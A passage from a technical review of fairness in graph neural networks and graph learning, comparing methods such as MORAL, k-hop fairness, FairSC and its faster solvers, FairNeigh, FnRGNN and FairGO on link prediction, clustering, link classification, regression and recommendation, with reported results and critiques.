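Mattos and colleagues tested MORAL on six graphs, with three runs each and a GCN encoder. The table gives NDKL and then precision, the share of the top 1,000 pairs that are real links. GraphAIR learns to alter the graph and features during training.

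| Method | Facebook | German | NBA | Credit | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwalk | 0.06 / 96% | 0.11 / 94% | 0.06 / 55% | 0.06 / 100% | 0.07 / 100% | 0.07 / 100% |
| FairAdj | 0.10 / 42% | 0.10 / 54% | 0.11 / 50% | Memory | Memory | Memory |
| GraphAIR | 0.13 / 96% | 0.07 / 73% | 0.09 / 69% | 0.67 / 100% | 0.09 / 97% | 0.26 / 100% |
| MORAL | 0.04 / 95% | 0.03 / 96% | 0.02 / 80% | 0.01 / 100% | 0.03 / 98% | 0.04 / 98% |

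GraphAIR's results on Credit show the flaw in the dyadic measure, ΔSP. GraphAIR had a seemingly perfect ΔSP of 0.00, but its NDKL of 0.67 was among the worst in the experiment. The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. On NBA, MORAL had a better NDKL than GraphAIR but a worse ΔSP (0.07 against 0.00).

MORAL's low NDKL is expected, however, because MORAL orders the types based only on the target, and chooses that order to minimise the same divergence that NDKL sums. Precision is more informative, and MORAL's was close to the best method's on most graphs. On NBA, the FairLP method reached 86% precision, but its NDKL was 0.20.

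The main dispute is over which target to use. Only 5% of the edges in Pokec-n join people from different groups, so about 5% of MORAL's suggestions do too. (Mattos and colleagues say the attribute is gender, but the figure matches Dai and Wang's for region.) With two groups of similar size, dyadic parity would require about 50%. A designer who thinks the existing segregation is unfair would reject a target that preserves it. One who thinks it reflects people's free choices, or where they live, might reject dyadic parity. MORAL accepts any target, so a platform could choose one in between, but there is no mathematical way to determine which is right.

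MORAL also needs more computation as the number of groups grows, since seven groups already produce 28 types of pair. On the Cora citation network, Mattos and colleagues therefore trained one model per topic instead of one per pair type. The resulting NDKL was 0.047, barely below the 0.048 of DELTR, a fair-ranking method.

Mattos and colleagues also argue that fair node embeddings can't guarantee fair links. If two people have matching positions in a graph and similar features, a standard GNN gives them nearly the same embedding even if they belong to different groups, so the model can't treat their links differently.

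### Fairness at a fixed distance

A model pushed to predict more between-group links will add the most likely ones, which are usually where the groups already mix. People deep inside a segregated cluster may not benefit. Marey and colleagues therefore measure fairness separately for pairs $k$ steps apart, which they call k-hop fairness. LinkedIn similarly separates second-degree contacts from more distant ones.

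For each person $v$, they consider everyone exactly $k$ steps away, a set $N_k(v)$, and compute the person's predicted access to group $s$:

$$f_s^{(k)}(v) = \frac{1}{|N_k(v)|}\sum_{u \in N_k(v),\; s_u = s} \hat{p}_{vu}$$

where $\hat{p}_{vu}$ is the predicted probability of a link. They average this over the members of each group and take the largest difference between two groups in their access to the same group. Everyone counts equally, whereas dyadic ΔSP gives more influence to people who appear in many pairs.

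This gap depends on the graph as well as the model. Suppose a model gives every pair a probability of 0.5. If the people two steps from members of A are 80% A, and those two steps from members of B are 30% A, the groups' access to A is 0.40 and 0.15, a gap of 0.25 even though the model treats all pairs alike. The experiments on Citeseer show the same effect. Four methods with AUCs between 49% and 52%, close to chance, had nearly identical gaps of about 0.30 at distance 1 and 0.26 at distance 2. To close the gap, a model must give higher scores to the rarer kind of pair.

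Marey and colleagues do this after training. They adjust the predicted probabilities of pairs at one distance, with a penalty on large changes. They used four real networks with 1,034 to 3,264 nodes and one synthetic network with three groups, and averaged the results over ten splits of the edges. Some of the results are:

| Network and model | Gap at distance 1 | AUC | Gap at distance 2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
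| Polblogs, GCN | 0.56 → 0.10 | 89% → 89% | 0.29 → 0.04 | 89% → 61% |
| Pokec, node2vec | 0.38 → 0.06 | 79% → 79% | 0.26 → 0.06 | 79% → 77% |
| Citeseer, node2vec | 0.50 → 0.05 | 74% → 74% | 0.39 → 0.06 | 74% → 72% |

The correction at distance 1 doesn't reduce accuracy because it has almost no practical effect. People one step apart in the training graph are already connected, so nobody needs to recommend them to each other. Friends of friends, at distance 2, are the most natural candidates for recommendation, and the loss of accuracy at that distance varied greatly. On Polblogs, the correction also raised the dyadic ΔEO from 9% to 40%. At distance 4 on Polblogs, the gap fell from 0.22 to 0.04 and AUC fell by only one point, but few real links form at that distance.

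Changing the graph before training affects several distances at once. When Marey and colleagues added edges to Polblogs to reduce the imbalance at distance 2, the imbalance also fell at distance 1 but rose at distance 3. Correcting the predictions avoids this, because each pair of nodes has only one distance. Computing the distances takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, so the method would be slow on a large social network.

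### Graph structure beyond homophily

All the methods above treat homophily as the source of the unfairness. Groups can also differ in how many well-connected members they have, how mixed each person's contacts are, and how easily information reaches them. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (Marey, Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these differences also affect fairness.

Suitable real networks are scarce, so the study uses generated ones. Nodes join one at a time and tend to attach to well-connected nodes. The chance that a new node attaches to an existing one depends on the existing node's weight, which is its number of edges, plus $e^{\beta} - 1$ if both nodes belong to the same group. With $\beta = 2$, a node with five edges has a weight of 11.4 for new nodes from its own group and 5 for others. A second parameter sets the group sizes.

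The generator has three versions, modelled on Polblogs, on a Facebook friendship network and on a co-authorship network. Polblogs is much more homophilous than the other two. Assortativity, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 if every edge joins members of the same group, is 0.81 for Polblogs, 0.06 for the Facebook network and 0.10 for the co-authorship network. Marey and colleagues varied the two parameters to generate 1,024 graphs with each version. For each graph, they computed 14 structural measures and had three standard models recommend ten new contacts to every node.

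Using the 14 measures, a random forest (a standard prediction model) explained at least 91% of the variation in the models' fairness gaps in every case. Assortativity alone explained 81% to 97% as much, so homophily was the main factor but not the only one.

They then tested six fairness methods on 256 graphs per version. Fairness varied much more from graph to graph than accuracy did, and no method did best throughout:

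- On the blog-like graphs, FLIP, MORAL and DeBayes (a method that removes group information through a biased prior) combined smaller parity gaps with higher accuracy.
- On the friendship graphs, FLIP and CrossWalk were the fairest, but each lost some accuracy.
- On the co-authorship graphs, only DeBayes clearly improved fairness. FairAdj and MORAL lost accuracy unnecessarily.

Marey and colleagues computed correlations controlling for assortativity, to separate the other factors from homophily. Greater inequality in the distribution of well-connected nodes, the mix of groups among each person's contacts, and the flow of information was still associated with a larger parity gap. For ΔEO, the direction of the relationship depended on the model and the type of graph.

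This is good evidence that a method's results on one network may not carry over to another, even if both are equally homophilous. It is weaker evidence about which structural feature matters, because the graphs within each version differ systematically only in homophily and group size. Once the analysis removes assortativity, much of the remaining variation probably comes from group size, which affects many of the other measures at once. An experiment that held homophily and group size fixed and varied only, for example, the distribution of well-connected nodes would be more convincing.

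### What the definition requires of the graph

Dyadic fairness applies only to links whose two ends both have the sensitive attribute. Friendships, co-authorships and links between political blogs meet this condition. Links between users and films do not, so recommending items to people needs a different definition. In a knowledge graph, a "married to" fact meets the condition but a "born in" fact does not. In a graph with several types of node, one could still apply the definition to only the links between people.

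MORAL's pair types and k-hop fairness also require both nodes in a pair to have a sensitive attribute, such as gender. Measuring distance doesn't help in a graph that links users only to films. Two users are always an even number of steps apart, and a user and a film are always an odd number apart. The model has to predict links between users and films, and films have no gender, so these pairs never have two genders to compare.

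Missing data is also a bigger problem for pairs than for individuals. If half of all users disclose their gender, independently of one another, only a quarter of pairs have two known genders. At the 14% disclosure rate among teenage Facebook users, only about 2% of pairs would. FairGNN's method of estimating missing attributes could be used for pairs, but when both attributes are missing, either estimate could be wrong.

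The graphs in all these experiments have one node type and do not change over time. Marey, Viard and Laclau extend their formulas to weighted and directed graphs but did not test them on such graphs. In a temporal graph, dyadic fairness still makes sense at any one moment. But attributes such as region can change, and the links people accept alter the graph that the model uses for later predictions.

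## What exists for clustering, link classification and other tasks?

Surveys of fair GNNs include very few methods for clustering. Chen and colleagues' 2023 survey, for example, lists clustering as a task for one method out of 30. Much of the work on fair graph clustering belongs to a separate field, spectral clustering, which finds clusters from the eigenvectors of a matrix and doesn't use message passing.

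### What makes a cluster fair

Fair clustering usually requires each cluster to have the same mix of groups as the whole population, since clustering has no labels or positive outcome and therefore no approval rates to compare. If 45% of a school's students are girls, about 45% of every cluster should be girls. In a homophilous network, ordinary clustering often produces clusters dominated by one group, because the most tightly connected people tend to belong to the same group.

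The requirement suits some uses better than others. A school that forms project teams from a friendship network may want mixed teams, but a health agency needs to find the actual communities in which a disease spreads, even if each contains only one group.

Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Guarantees for Spectral Clustering with Fairness Constraints*, took this requirement from earlier work on points in space and applied it to graphs. They measure it with the balance of a cluster $C$:

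$$\mathrm{balance}(C) = \min_{s \neq s'} \frac{|V_s \cap C|}{|V_{s'} \cap C|}$$

where $V_s$ is the set of nodes in group $s$. The balance is 1 if every group has the same number of members in the cluster, and 0 if a group is missing. When the groups differ in size, some cluster must fall short of 1. With six nodes in group A and four in group B, the least balanced cluster can reach at most 4/6, or 0.67.

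| Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Balance of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 2 B | 3 A, 2 B | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 A, 1 B | 2 A, 3 B | 0.25 and 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 2 A, 2 B | 4 A, 2 B | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first split is exactly fair because both clusters are 60% A, like the population. The last split is less fair, with clusters that are 50% and 67% A, but its average balance is higher. Experiments in this field usually report average balance, so a higher score doesn't always mean a fairer clustering.

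### The fairness constraint

Spectral clustering looks for $k$ clusters with few edges between them. Minimising the number of cut edges alone would often split off a single node, so the RatioCut objective divides the edges leaving each cluster by the cluster's size:

$$\mathrm{RatioCut} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{Cut}(C_l)}{|C_l|} = \mathrm{Tr}(H^\top L H)$$

Here $L$ is the Laplacian of the graph, and $H$ has one row per node and one column per cluster. The entry $H_{il}$ is $1/\sqrt{|C_l|}$ if node $i$ is in cluster $l$ and 0 otherwise. The trace has the same form as InFoRM's penalty, with edges in place of similarities. An edge between two clusters adds $1/|C|$ to the trace for each cluster $C$ it connects, and an edge inside a cluster adds nothing.

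Kleindessner and colleagues show that proportional clusters amount to a linear constraint on $H$. Let $f_i$ be 1 if node $i$ belongs to group $s$ and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the group's share of the population, and let $q_l$ be its share of cluster $l$. Then for each cluster,

$$\sum_{i}(f_i - p)\,H_{il} = \sqrt{|C_l|}\,(q_l - p)$$

The right-hand side is zero exactly when $q_l = p$, that is, when the group's share of the cluster equals its share of the population.

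In the ten-node example, group A's share is 0.6, so each A node has the coefficient $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and each B node has $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. A cluster of three A and two B gives

$$\frac{3(0.4) - 2(0.6)}{\sqrt{5}} = 0$$

so it meets the constraint. A cluster of four A and one B gives $(1.6 - 0.6)/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, and the remaining cluster of two A and three B gives $-0.45$. Putting the coefficients for each group into a column of a matrix $F$ turns the whole requirement into $F^\top H = 0$. One group needs no column of its own, because if all the other groups are proportional, the last one must be too.

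Finding the best $H$ of this form is too slow for all but small graphs. Spectral clustering therefore lets $H$ contain any real numbers, as long as its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The columns of the best $H$ are then the eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. Each node has a row of $k$ coordinates in $H$, and the k-means algorithm groups nodes with similar rows. The fair version, which later papers call FairSC, restricts the search to matrices that satisfy $F^\top H = 0$.

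Once $H$ can contain any numbers, the constraint no longer guarantees proportional clusters. It only forces each group's average coordinates to equal the overall average. K-means can still separate two groups that have the same average but different spreads, for example if one group sits in the middle and the other at both ends. The covariance term in FairGNN has a similar limitation because it also detects only linear relations.

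### How well it works

Kleindessner and colleagues first tested FairSC on random graphs that could plausibly be divided by demographic group or by intended cluster. Two nodes are most likely to share an edge if they have the same group and cluster, less likely if they have only the same group, even less likely if they have only the same cluster, and least likely if they have neither in common. Standard spectral clustering tends to return the demographic groups, while FairSC found the intended, proportional clusters once the graphs were large enough. They also prove that the share of nodes FairSC misplaces approaches zero as such graphs grow, provided that the groups and clusters have equal sizes and the graph is dense enough.

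FairSC requires a group label for every person, but it still works when some labels are wrong. When Kleindessner and colleagues relabelled a random share of the first group as members of the second, the results remained good until that share exceeded about 15%. At 70%, FairSC was no better than standard clustering. These errors were random, whereas a model that predicts missing labels from people's friends would make errors that depend on the graph.

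The real networks in the same paper have only 127 to 193 nodes. On two networks of high-school students with gender as the attribute, average balance rose by between 10% and 34%, with almost no change in the quality of the cut. On a network of drug users in Hartford, Connecticut, the two versions of the method raised average balance by 5% and 18% for gender, and by 86% and 167% for ethnicity, though the cut got moderately worse for ethnicity.

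Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Spectral Clustering with Group Fairness Constraints*, give enough detail on one school network, FacebookNet, to show how far the result is from exact fairness. The network has 70 girls and 85 boys, and the shares they report correspond to these counts:

| Method | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spectral clustering | 47 girls, 25 boys | 23 girls, 60 boys | 0.46 |
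| FairSC | 29 girls, 53 boys | 41 girls, 32 boys | 0.66 |
| Proportional clusters of FairSC's sizes | 37 girls, 45 boys | 33 girls, 40 boys | 0.82 |

FairSC closed a little over half of the gap in average balance between standard clustering and proportional clusters. A school that needed exact proportions would still have to move about eight girls and eight boys between clusters.

### Faster solvers

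FairSC uses dense matrices with almost $n^2$ entries. For 30,000 nodes, one such matrix takes about 7 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. The running time grows as $n^3$. Most later work on the constraint has aimed to solve the problem faster.

Wang and colleagues' method, s-FairSC, solves the same problem without building these matrices. It projects each candidate vector onto the space where the constraint holds, which requires only the few columns of $F$. The projection creates extra eigenvalues of zero with useless eigenvectors, so s-FairSC shifts those eigenvalues above the range the solver searches. The remaining work is multiplying a sparse matrix by vectors, and the time this takes grows roughly with the number of edges. On random graphs with 4,000 nodes, s-FairSC was 12 times as fast as FairSC. On a network of 5,576 users of the music site Last.fm, it was seven times as fast for five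 or more clusters. On FacebookNet, s-FairSC's two clusters had the same make-up as FairSC's.

FairAD, from Vuong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairAD*, replaces the problem with an easier one in three steps:

1. It gives each node a random number and repeatedly averages the numbers over neighbours, correcting them each time so that they nearly satisfy the fairness constraint. Strongly connected nodes end up with similar numbers. After ten such runs, FairAD computes new edge weights from the differences.
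2. It shrinks the reweighted graph to a few dozen representative nodes and applies ordinary spectral clustering to them.
3. It assigns every other node to a cluster by solving a system of linear equations in which the representatives' clusters are fixed.

Vuong and colleagues report these running times on random graphs with two groups and five clusters:

| Method | 20,000 nodes | 30,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
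| Standard spectral clustering | 53 s | 89 s |
| FairSC | 1,137 s | 4,439 s |
| s-FairSC | 578 s | 1,099 s |
| FairAD | 65 s | 140 s |

All three fair methods recovered the intended clusters in most of these tests. FairAD was about 5 to 12 times as fast as s-FairSC, depending on the setting, although the paper's text gives a figure of more than ten times for every setting.

The comparison partly reflects differences in software and hardware. FairAD ran on a GPU, which made it roughly ten times as fast on the larger real graphs as it was on a CPU. Vuong and colleagues don't say whether the other methods also ran on a GPU. In their tests, s-FairSC took 11 or 12 times as long as standard clustering in the settings above, whereas Wang and colleagues found it only slightly slower on graphs of up to 10,000 nodes.

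FairAD had the highest average balance on each of six real datasets. It beat FairSC and s-FairSC by about 20% on average on NBA, German and LastFM, and beat s-FairSC by 10% to 15% on Recidivism, Deezer and Credit. But Vuong and colleagues report no measure of cut quality on these datasets. Assigning nodes to clusters at random would also produce nearly proportional clusters, so good balance has little value without evidence that the clusters still group connected nodes together.

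The same objection applies to Fair-SMW, a method from Ojeda-Ruiz, Lee and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on FairAD. Fair-SMW changes the matrix so that the eigenvector solver needs fewer restarts. On Deezer, a network of 28,281 users of a music service, it needed 14 restarts and took under one second, while s-FairSC needed 605 and took over 30 seconds, with comparable balance. On the German dataset, the same version of Fair-SMW was the slowest method because its k-means step took longer. The experiments don't include FairAD, so it's unclear whether Fair-SMW is faster.

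### Spreading each person's representatives

The group constraint requires every node to have a category. *Consistency of Constrained Spectral Clustering under Graph Induced Fair Planted Partitions* (Gupta and Dukkipati, 2022) replaces the categories with a second graph on the same nodes, called the representation graph, in which an edge means that two nodes can represent each other's interests. The paper's example is a news service that clusters articles by cross-references. Articles with similar political views would be connected in the representation graph, and the service would want each topic cluster to contain a range of views.

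The constraint applies to every node $i$ and every cluster $C_k$:

$$\frac{|C_k \cap N_R(i)|}{|C_k|} = \frac{|N_R(i)|}{n}$$

where $N_R(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours in the representation graph. If 30% of all nodes can represent a person, then 30% of each cluster must consist of those nodes. The group constraint is a special case. In the ten-node example, suppose every A node is connected to all six A nodes, including itself, and every B node to all four B nodes. An A node's representatives are then 60% of the population and must be 60% of each cluster, exactly as before.

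This differs from the individual fairness in InFoRM, which Kang and colleagues also tested on spectral clustering. InFoRM gives similar nodes similar coordinates, which tends to put them in the same cluster, while Gupta and Dukkipati spread similar nodes across clusters. These goals would conflict if both methods used the same similarity matrix, but both can make sense because they use different kinds of similarity. InFoRM's similarity matrix should reflect what is relevant to the outcome, such as a customer's tastes, while the representation graph should reflect sensitive attributes.

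The individual constraint is often impossible to meet exactly; for example, a node with only two representatives can't have one in each of three clusters. Gupta and Dukkipati therefore solve a relaxed version, as FairSC does, and simplify the representation graph if it imposes too many separate conditions. The running time again grows with $n^3$.

Gupta and Dukkipati tested their method on random graphs and on a United Nations trade network of 214 countries and 364 commodities. Trade in half of the commodities formed the graph to cluster, and trade in the other half the representation graph. Their method had a higher ratio of individual balance to RatioCut than the group method. The comparison favours their method, because the group method needs groups and they had to create these by clustering the representation graph. Their method also needs only the representation graph, not the attributes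 themselves, which they present as a privacy benefit. The benefit is small if the representation graph consists of separate blocks, since anyone who sees the blocks can tell who belongs together.

### Using the constraint in a GNN

None of these papers tests a GNN, but the constraint would fit one. If a GNN outputs the probability $p_{il}$ that node $i$ belongs to cluster $l$, a designer could replace $H$ with the matrix $P$ of these probabilities and add $\lVert F^\top P \rVert^2$ to the training objective. The penalty is zero when each group's expected share of every cluster equals its share of the population, which is closer to the original requirement than equal average coordinates.

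The penalty is also zero if every node is equally likely to join every cluster, so the rest of the objective would have to reward definite assignments. On a graph with several node types, the designer could set the rows of $F$ to zero for nodes that have no group, such as films, and require proportional shares only among users.

### Why link classification needs its own measure

Dyadic fairness compares how often a model predicts links within and between groups. In link classification, the edges are given and the model labels them, such as by whether a payment is fraudulent or whether one user trusts another. The corresponding measure therefore compares how often edges within and between groups receive a certain label.

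Suppose a bank's model flags payments as suspicious at these rates:

| Payments | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two members of A | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Between two members of B | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Between A and B | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |

The flag rate is 1% for payments within groups and 5% for payments between them, so the dyadic gap is 4 percentage points. But about 1.3% of the payments that an average member of A sends or receives are flagged, compared with 3.4% for B, because a much larger share of B's payments cross between the groups. A bank would therefore need to compare flag rates for people as well as for pairs.

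Link classification computes rates only over existing edges, so a model can't get a tiny gap just because most possible pairs have no link, as it can in link prediction. But it adds other problems. Many edges have a direction, and a payment from A to B may be more or less likely to be flagged than one from B to A. With three or more labels, such as friend, relative and colleague, each label has its own gap. The labels used as ground truth can also be biased. If investigators check payments between groups more often, they will find more fraud there, and a model that matches their records will reproduce that bias.

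Some link prediction methods have no clear use in link classification. K-hop fairness, for example, compares pairs of nodes at different distances, but nodes joined by a known edge are always one step apart. Methods that remove group information from the embeddings could carry over, because models for both tasks make predictions from the embeddings of two nodes.

### FairNeigh

*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) describes itself as the first work on fair link classification. Its method, FairNeigh, changes which neighbours each node receives messages from, so it can be used for several tasks. The paper scores the mix of sensitive values among each node's neighbours, with 0 meaning that all neighbours share one value. In the Cora citation network, about 90% of nodes score 0.

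FairNeigh has two definitions of a fair neighbourhood. Under the exact one, every sensitive value is equally common among the neighbours. Under the relaxed one, the node's own value is as common as the most common other value. To meet the exact definition, FairNeigh adds

$$n_{is} = |N_i^{s_{\max}}| - |N_i^{s}|$$

neighbours with value $s$ to node $i$, where $N_i^s$ is the set of its neighbours with that value and $s_{\max}$ is the most common value.

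Suppose a hospital has three kinds of job, and a nurse has been in contact with six nurses, two doctors and one administrator. Exact fairness adds four doctors and five administrators, so half of the resulting 18 contacts never happened. The version for link prediction balances only the two most common jobs, so it adds just four doctors, for a total of 13 contacts.

This satisfies the relaxed definition for the nurse, but not for an administrator with the same contacts, who would have equal numbers of nurses and doctors as contacts but still only one administrator. The rule therefore matches the definition only for nodes whose own value is one of the two most common among their neighbors.

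With two groups, a fair neighbourhood has half its nodes from each. Averaging over neighbours multiplies the gap between group means by $2\chi - 1$, which is zero at that share, so one round of averaging should remove the gap. FairNeigh combines the neighbours' average with the node's own features, which can still reveal its group.

The general version can draw the new neighbours from the whole graph, while the version for link prediction picks nodes two steps away and prefers those that share many neighbours with the original node. These are the most likely to have a real but unobserved link to it, so adding them can raise accuracy. In a segregated network, though, all nodes within two steps may belong to the same group, which leaves none suitable to add.

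In a second stage, FairNeigh selects neighbours at random from the new set. This lets the designer control the ratio of real to added edges and the mix of groups. The process can repeat in each training round. On Cora, only about 10% of the resulting neighbourhoods scored below 0.8, and none scored 0.

Chen and colleagues report that FairNeigh improved both fairness and accuracy in most of their tests across tasks. For link classification, the added edges can carry messages but can't serve as training examples, because they have no true label. The evidence for this task must be thin, because Chen and colleagues' later survey lists only one dataset for it, with 75 people.

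### Node regression

A model that predicts an income or a risk score has no rate of positive predictions, so $\Delta_{SP}$ doesn't apply directly. *FairProp* compares the groups' average predictions. *FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) adds the difference in variance and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If a model predicts 20 and 40 for the two members of one group and 30 for both members of the other, the averages are equal, but the variances differ by 100 and the Wasserstein distance is 10.

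Like $\Delta_{SP}$, all three measures compare predictions without using the true values. A model could therefore have zero gaps and still make much larger errors for one group. A designer who cares about this difference can also compare the average error in each group.

During training, Park and Lim's method, FnRGNN, reweights the edges and penalises differences between the groups' embeddings and between their predictions. The penalty on predictions covers the mean, variance and overall shape of their distributions.

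The edge weights are puzzling:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)\, e^{-\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \neq s_j]}$$

The exponential factor weakens edges between groups, whereas SF-GNN weakens edges within groups and FairSIN's variant strengthens edges between them. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal feature similarity, a neighbourhood that is 80% same-group would be weighted as if it were 92% same-group. In a homophilous network, this should make the group easier to infer from the averaged features, which the two penalties would then have to undo.

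Park and Lim tested FnRGNN on Pokec-z, Pokec-n, NBA and German, with five runs each. They adapted several classification methods by replacing the training loss with mean squared error. FMP changes message passing, and GMMD aligns the groups' embeddings.

| Method | Pokec-z, squared error | Pokec-z, mean gap | NBA, squared error | NBA, mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMP | 0.318 | 0.027 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
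| FairGNN | 0.692 | 0.042 | 1.142 | 0.220 |
| GMMD | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.350 | 0.116 |
| REDRESS | Memory | Memory | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| GCN with mean matching | 0.433 | 0.008 | 1.641 | 0.550 |
| FnRGNN | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.150 | 0.042 |

On Pokec-z, GMMD was more accurate than FnRGNN but had a mean gap more than four times as large. The GCN with mean matching had the smallest gap but about seven times FnRGNN's error. On NBA, where the task is to predict a player's minutes per game, FnRGNN was clearly the most accurate.

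FMP and REDRESS had smaller gaps than FnRGNN on NBA, but possibly only because they predicted close to the average for every player. If Park and Lim scaled the target to a variance of 1, as is common, a model that always predicted the average would have a squared error of about 1 and a gap of zero. The other results suggest that the adapted methods were poorly suited to the task. EDITS had a squared error of 746 on NBA, and the GCN that was supposed to match the group means had the second-largest mean gap. FnRGNN's lead may therefore be due as much to weak baselines as to its design.

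### Outlier detection and graph classification

Outlier detection flags nodes that differ from the rest, such as fake accounts, and has a fairness benchmark called FairGAD. The measures for node classification apply directly, because each node is either flagged or not, but they are hard to interpret when few nodes are flagged. If a detector flags 2% of one group and 0.5% of another, $\Delta_{SP}$ is only 1.5 percentage points, although members of the first group are four times as likely to be flagged. The ratio of the two rates is more informative. $\Delta_{EO}$ is unstable because it depends on the few true outliers. In a group of 5,000 people with 50 true outliers, changing the prediction for one of those outliers changes the group's detection rate by two percentage points.

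In graph classification, group fairness requires a sensitive attribute for the whole graph. A molecule has no such attribute, but a graph of the connections between regions of a patient's brain does, because the patient has a gender and an age. For such graphs, a designer could compute $\Delta_{SP}$ over patients and train an adversary on the pooled embedding. Methods that rebalance neighbourhoods would not apply, since all the nodes in a graph belong to the same patient. The two graph classification methods in Luo and colleagues' survey instead address fairness between the organisations that supply the data.

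## What exists for bipartite graphs of users and items?

Recommendation is link prediction between two sets of nodes. Edges join users to the items they have watched, bought or visited, and the model predicts which missing edges are likely. Let $R$ have a row for each user, a column for each item and a 1 for every observed pair. The adjacency matrix is then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & R \\ R^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

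The zero blocks mean that no edge joins two users or two items, so messages pass only between users and items in each round of message passing. LightGCN, a popular GNN for recommendation, only averages these messages, and its only learned parameters are the initial embeddings. It scores each user-item pair by the dot product of their final embeddings and shows each user the $k$ items with the highest scores.

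Dyadic fairness has no meaning here, because a film has no gender and so can't belong to the same group as a user.

Gender still gets into the model through people's choices. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, note that men in MovieLens, a standard dataset of film ratings, rate more films than women and tend to prefer action and science fiction. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, tested how well a classifier could guess a MovieLens user's gender from embeddings at different distances. The table gives the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing:

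| Embeddings used | Matrix factorisation (no message passing) | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 66% | 70% |
| The films they rated | 62% | 68% |
| Users two steps away | 51% | 58% |
| Films three steps away | 50% | 51% |

The films reveal almost as much about the user as the user's own embedding does. The GCN also leaks more than the model without message passing, as in the social networks discussed earlier.

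### What replaces dyadic fairness

Researchers have used several definitions of fairness in place of the dyadic one:

- **Equal quality.** Recommendations are equally good for each group of users. Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, measure the gap between two groups in NDCG, the score for ranking quality that REDRESS also uses.
- **Equal recommendations.** Each film appears on the lists of the same share of men and women.
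- **Hidden attributes.** Nobody can infer a user's gender from the embeddings.
- **Fair exposure.** Those who provide the items, such as musicians or restaurants, get a reasonable share of the recommendations.

These goals can conflict. Suppose men like only action films, women like only dramas, and everyone gets ten films they like. Both groups get equally good recommendations, but their lists have no films in common. If everyone got the same ten action films, the lists would be identical but useless to women. Equal recommendations make more sense for jobs than for films, because a difference between men's and women's past clicks on jobs may itself result from discrimination.

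### Filters for any combination of attributes

In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) imagine a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". Checking every possible recommendation for dependence on gender would be impractical. But if a movie's score depends on the user only through the user's embedding, making that embedding independent of gender makes every score independent of gender.

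Users may want to hide different things, and with $K$ attributes there are $2^K$ combinations. Bose and Hamilton avoid training a model for each by training one filter per attribute. A filter $f_k$ is a small neural network that takes an embedding and returns one without attribute $k$. For a set $S$ of attributes to hide, the user's embedding becomes the average

$$z_u^S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} f_k(z_u)$$

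Averaging the filters' outputs could leave gender in the result, because the age filter's output may still contain it. To prevent this, each training step uses a random set of attributes, and a separate adversary tries to predict each one from the average. The adversaries use only nodes that have sensitive attributes, so the method works even though films have none.

Bose and Hamilton tested the filters on three datasets. In the table, "leakage" measures how well a new classifier trained afterwards can predict the attributes.

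| Dataset | Attributes to hide | Leakage (AUC) | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M: 6,040 users and their film ratings | Gender, age, occupation | Gender: 71% → 51% | Rating error: 0.865 → 1.01 |
| Reddit: 366,797 users and about 19,000 communities | Whether the user commented in each of ten communities | Close to chance | About 10% worse |
| Freebase15k-237: 14,940 entities in a knowledge graph | Three type labels, such as award nominee | 97–99% → 77–81% | Average rank of the right answer: 285 → 542 |

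Bose and Hamilton also report a loss of accuracy of roughly 10% on MovieLens, but their figures imply 17%. On Reddit, the filters also worked for combinations of attributes that never occurred in training, with an AUC only 0.025 higher than for combinations seen in training. On Freebase, type labels help to predict facts, so removing them makes the predictions worse. Training a separate model for each label gave nearly the same leakage (81–82%) and a much better average rank of 320.

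None of the three models is a GNN. Two look up a learned embedding for each node, and the one for Freebase uses TransD, an embedding method for knowledge graphs. The filters can take embeddings from any model.

### Removing what the neighbourhood reveals

FairGO, the method of Wu and colleagues, applies similar filters to the finished embeddings of any recommender, so a company doesn't have to retrain its model. FairGO filters films as well as users, and its adversaries work from two inputs. One is the user's filtered embedding $f_u$. The other is a summary of the films the user rated,

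$$p_u = \frac{\sum_v r_{uv} f_v}{\sum_v r_{uv}}$$

where $r_{uv}$ is the user's rating of film $v$. A more elaborate version adds nodes two steps away and learns how to combine the distances.

These are the results for gender on MovieLens-1M:

| Method | Rating error | Leakage (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 0.856 | 70% |
| Equal average predictions | 0.862 | 84% |
| Bose and Hamilton | 0.920 | 52% |
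| FairGO with a GCN | 0.907 | 50% |

The second method penalises differences between men's and women's average predicted ratings. It made gender easier to guess, possibly because a model has to encode gender to correct for it. Equalising predictions and hiding attributes such as gender are therefore separate goals in practice.

FairGO's advantage over Bose and Hamilton's filters is smaller when both methods hide gender, age and occupation together. Their rating errors were then almost identical (0.919 for both), and the AUC for predicting gender was 51% for FairGO and 54% for the filters. Wu and colleagues measured leakage with a linear classifier, which can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

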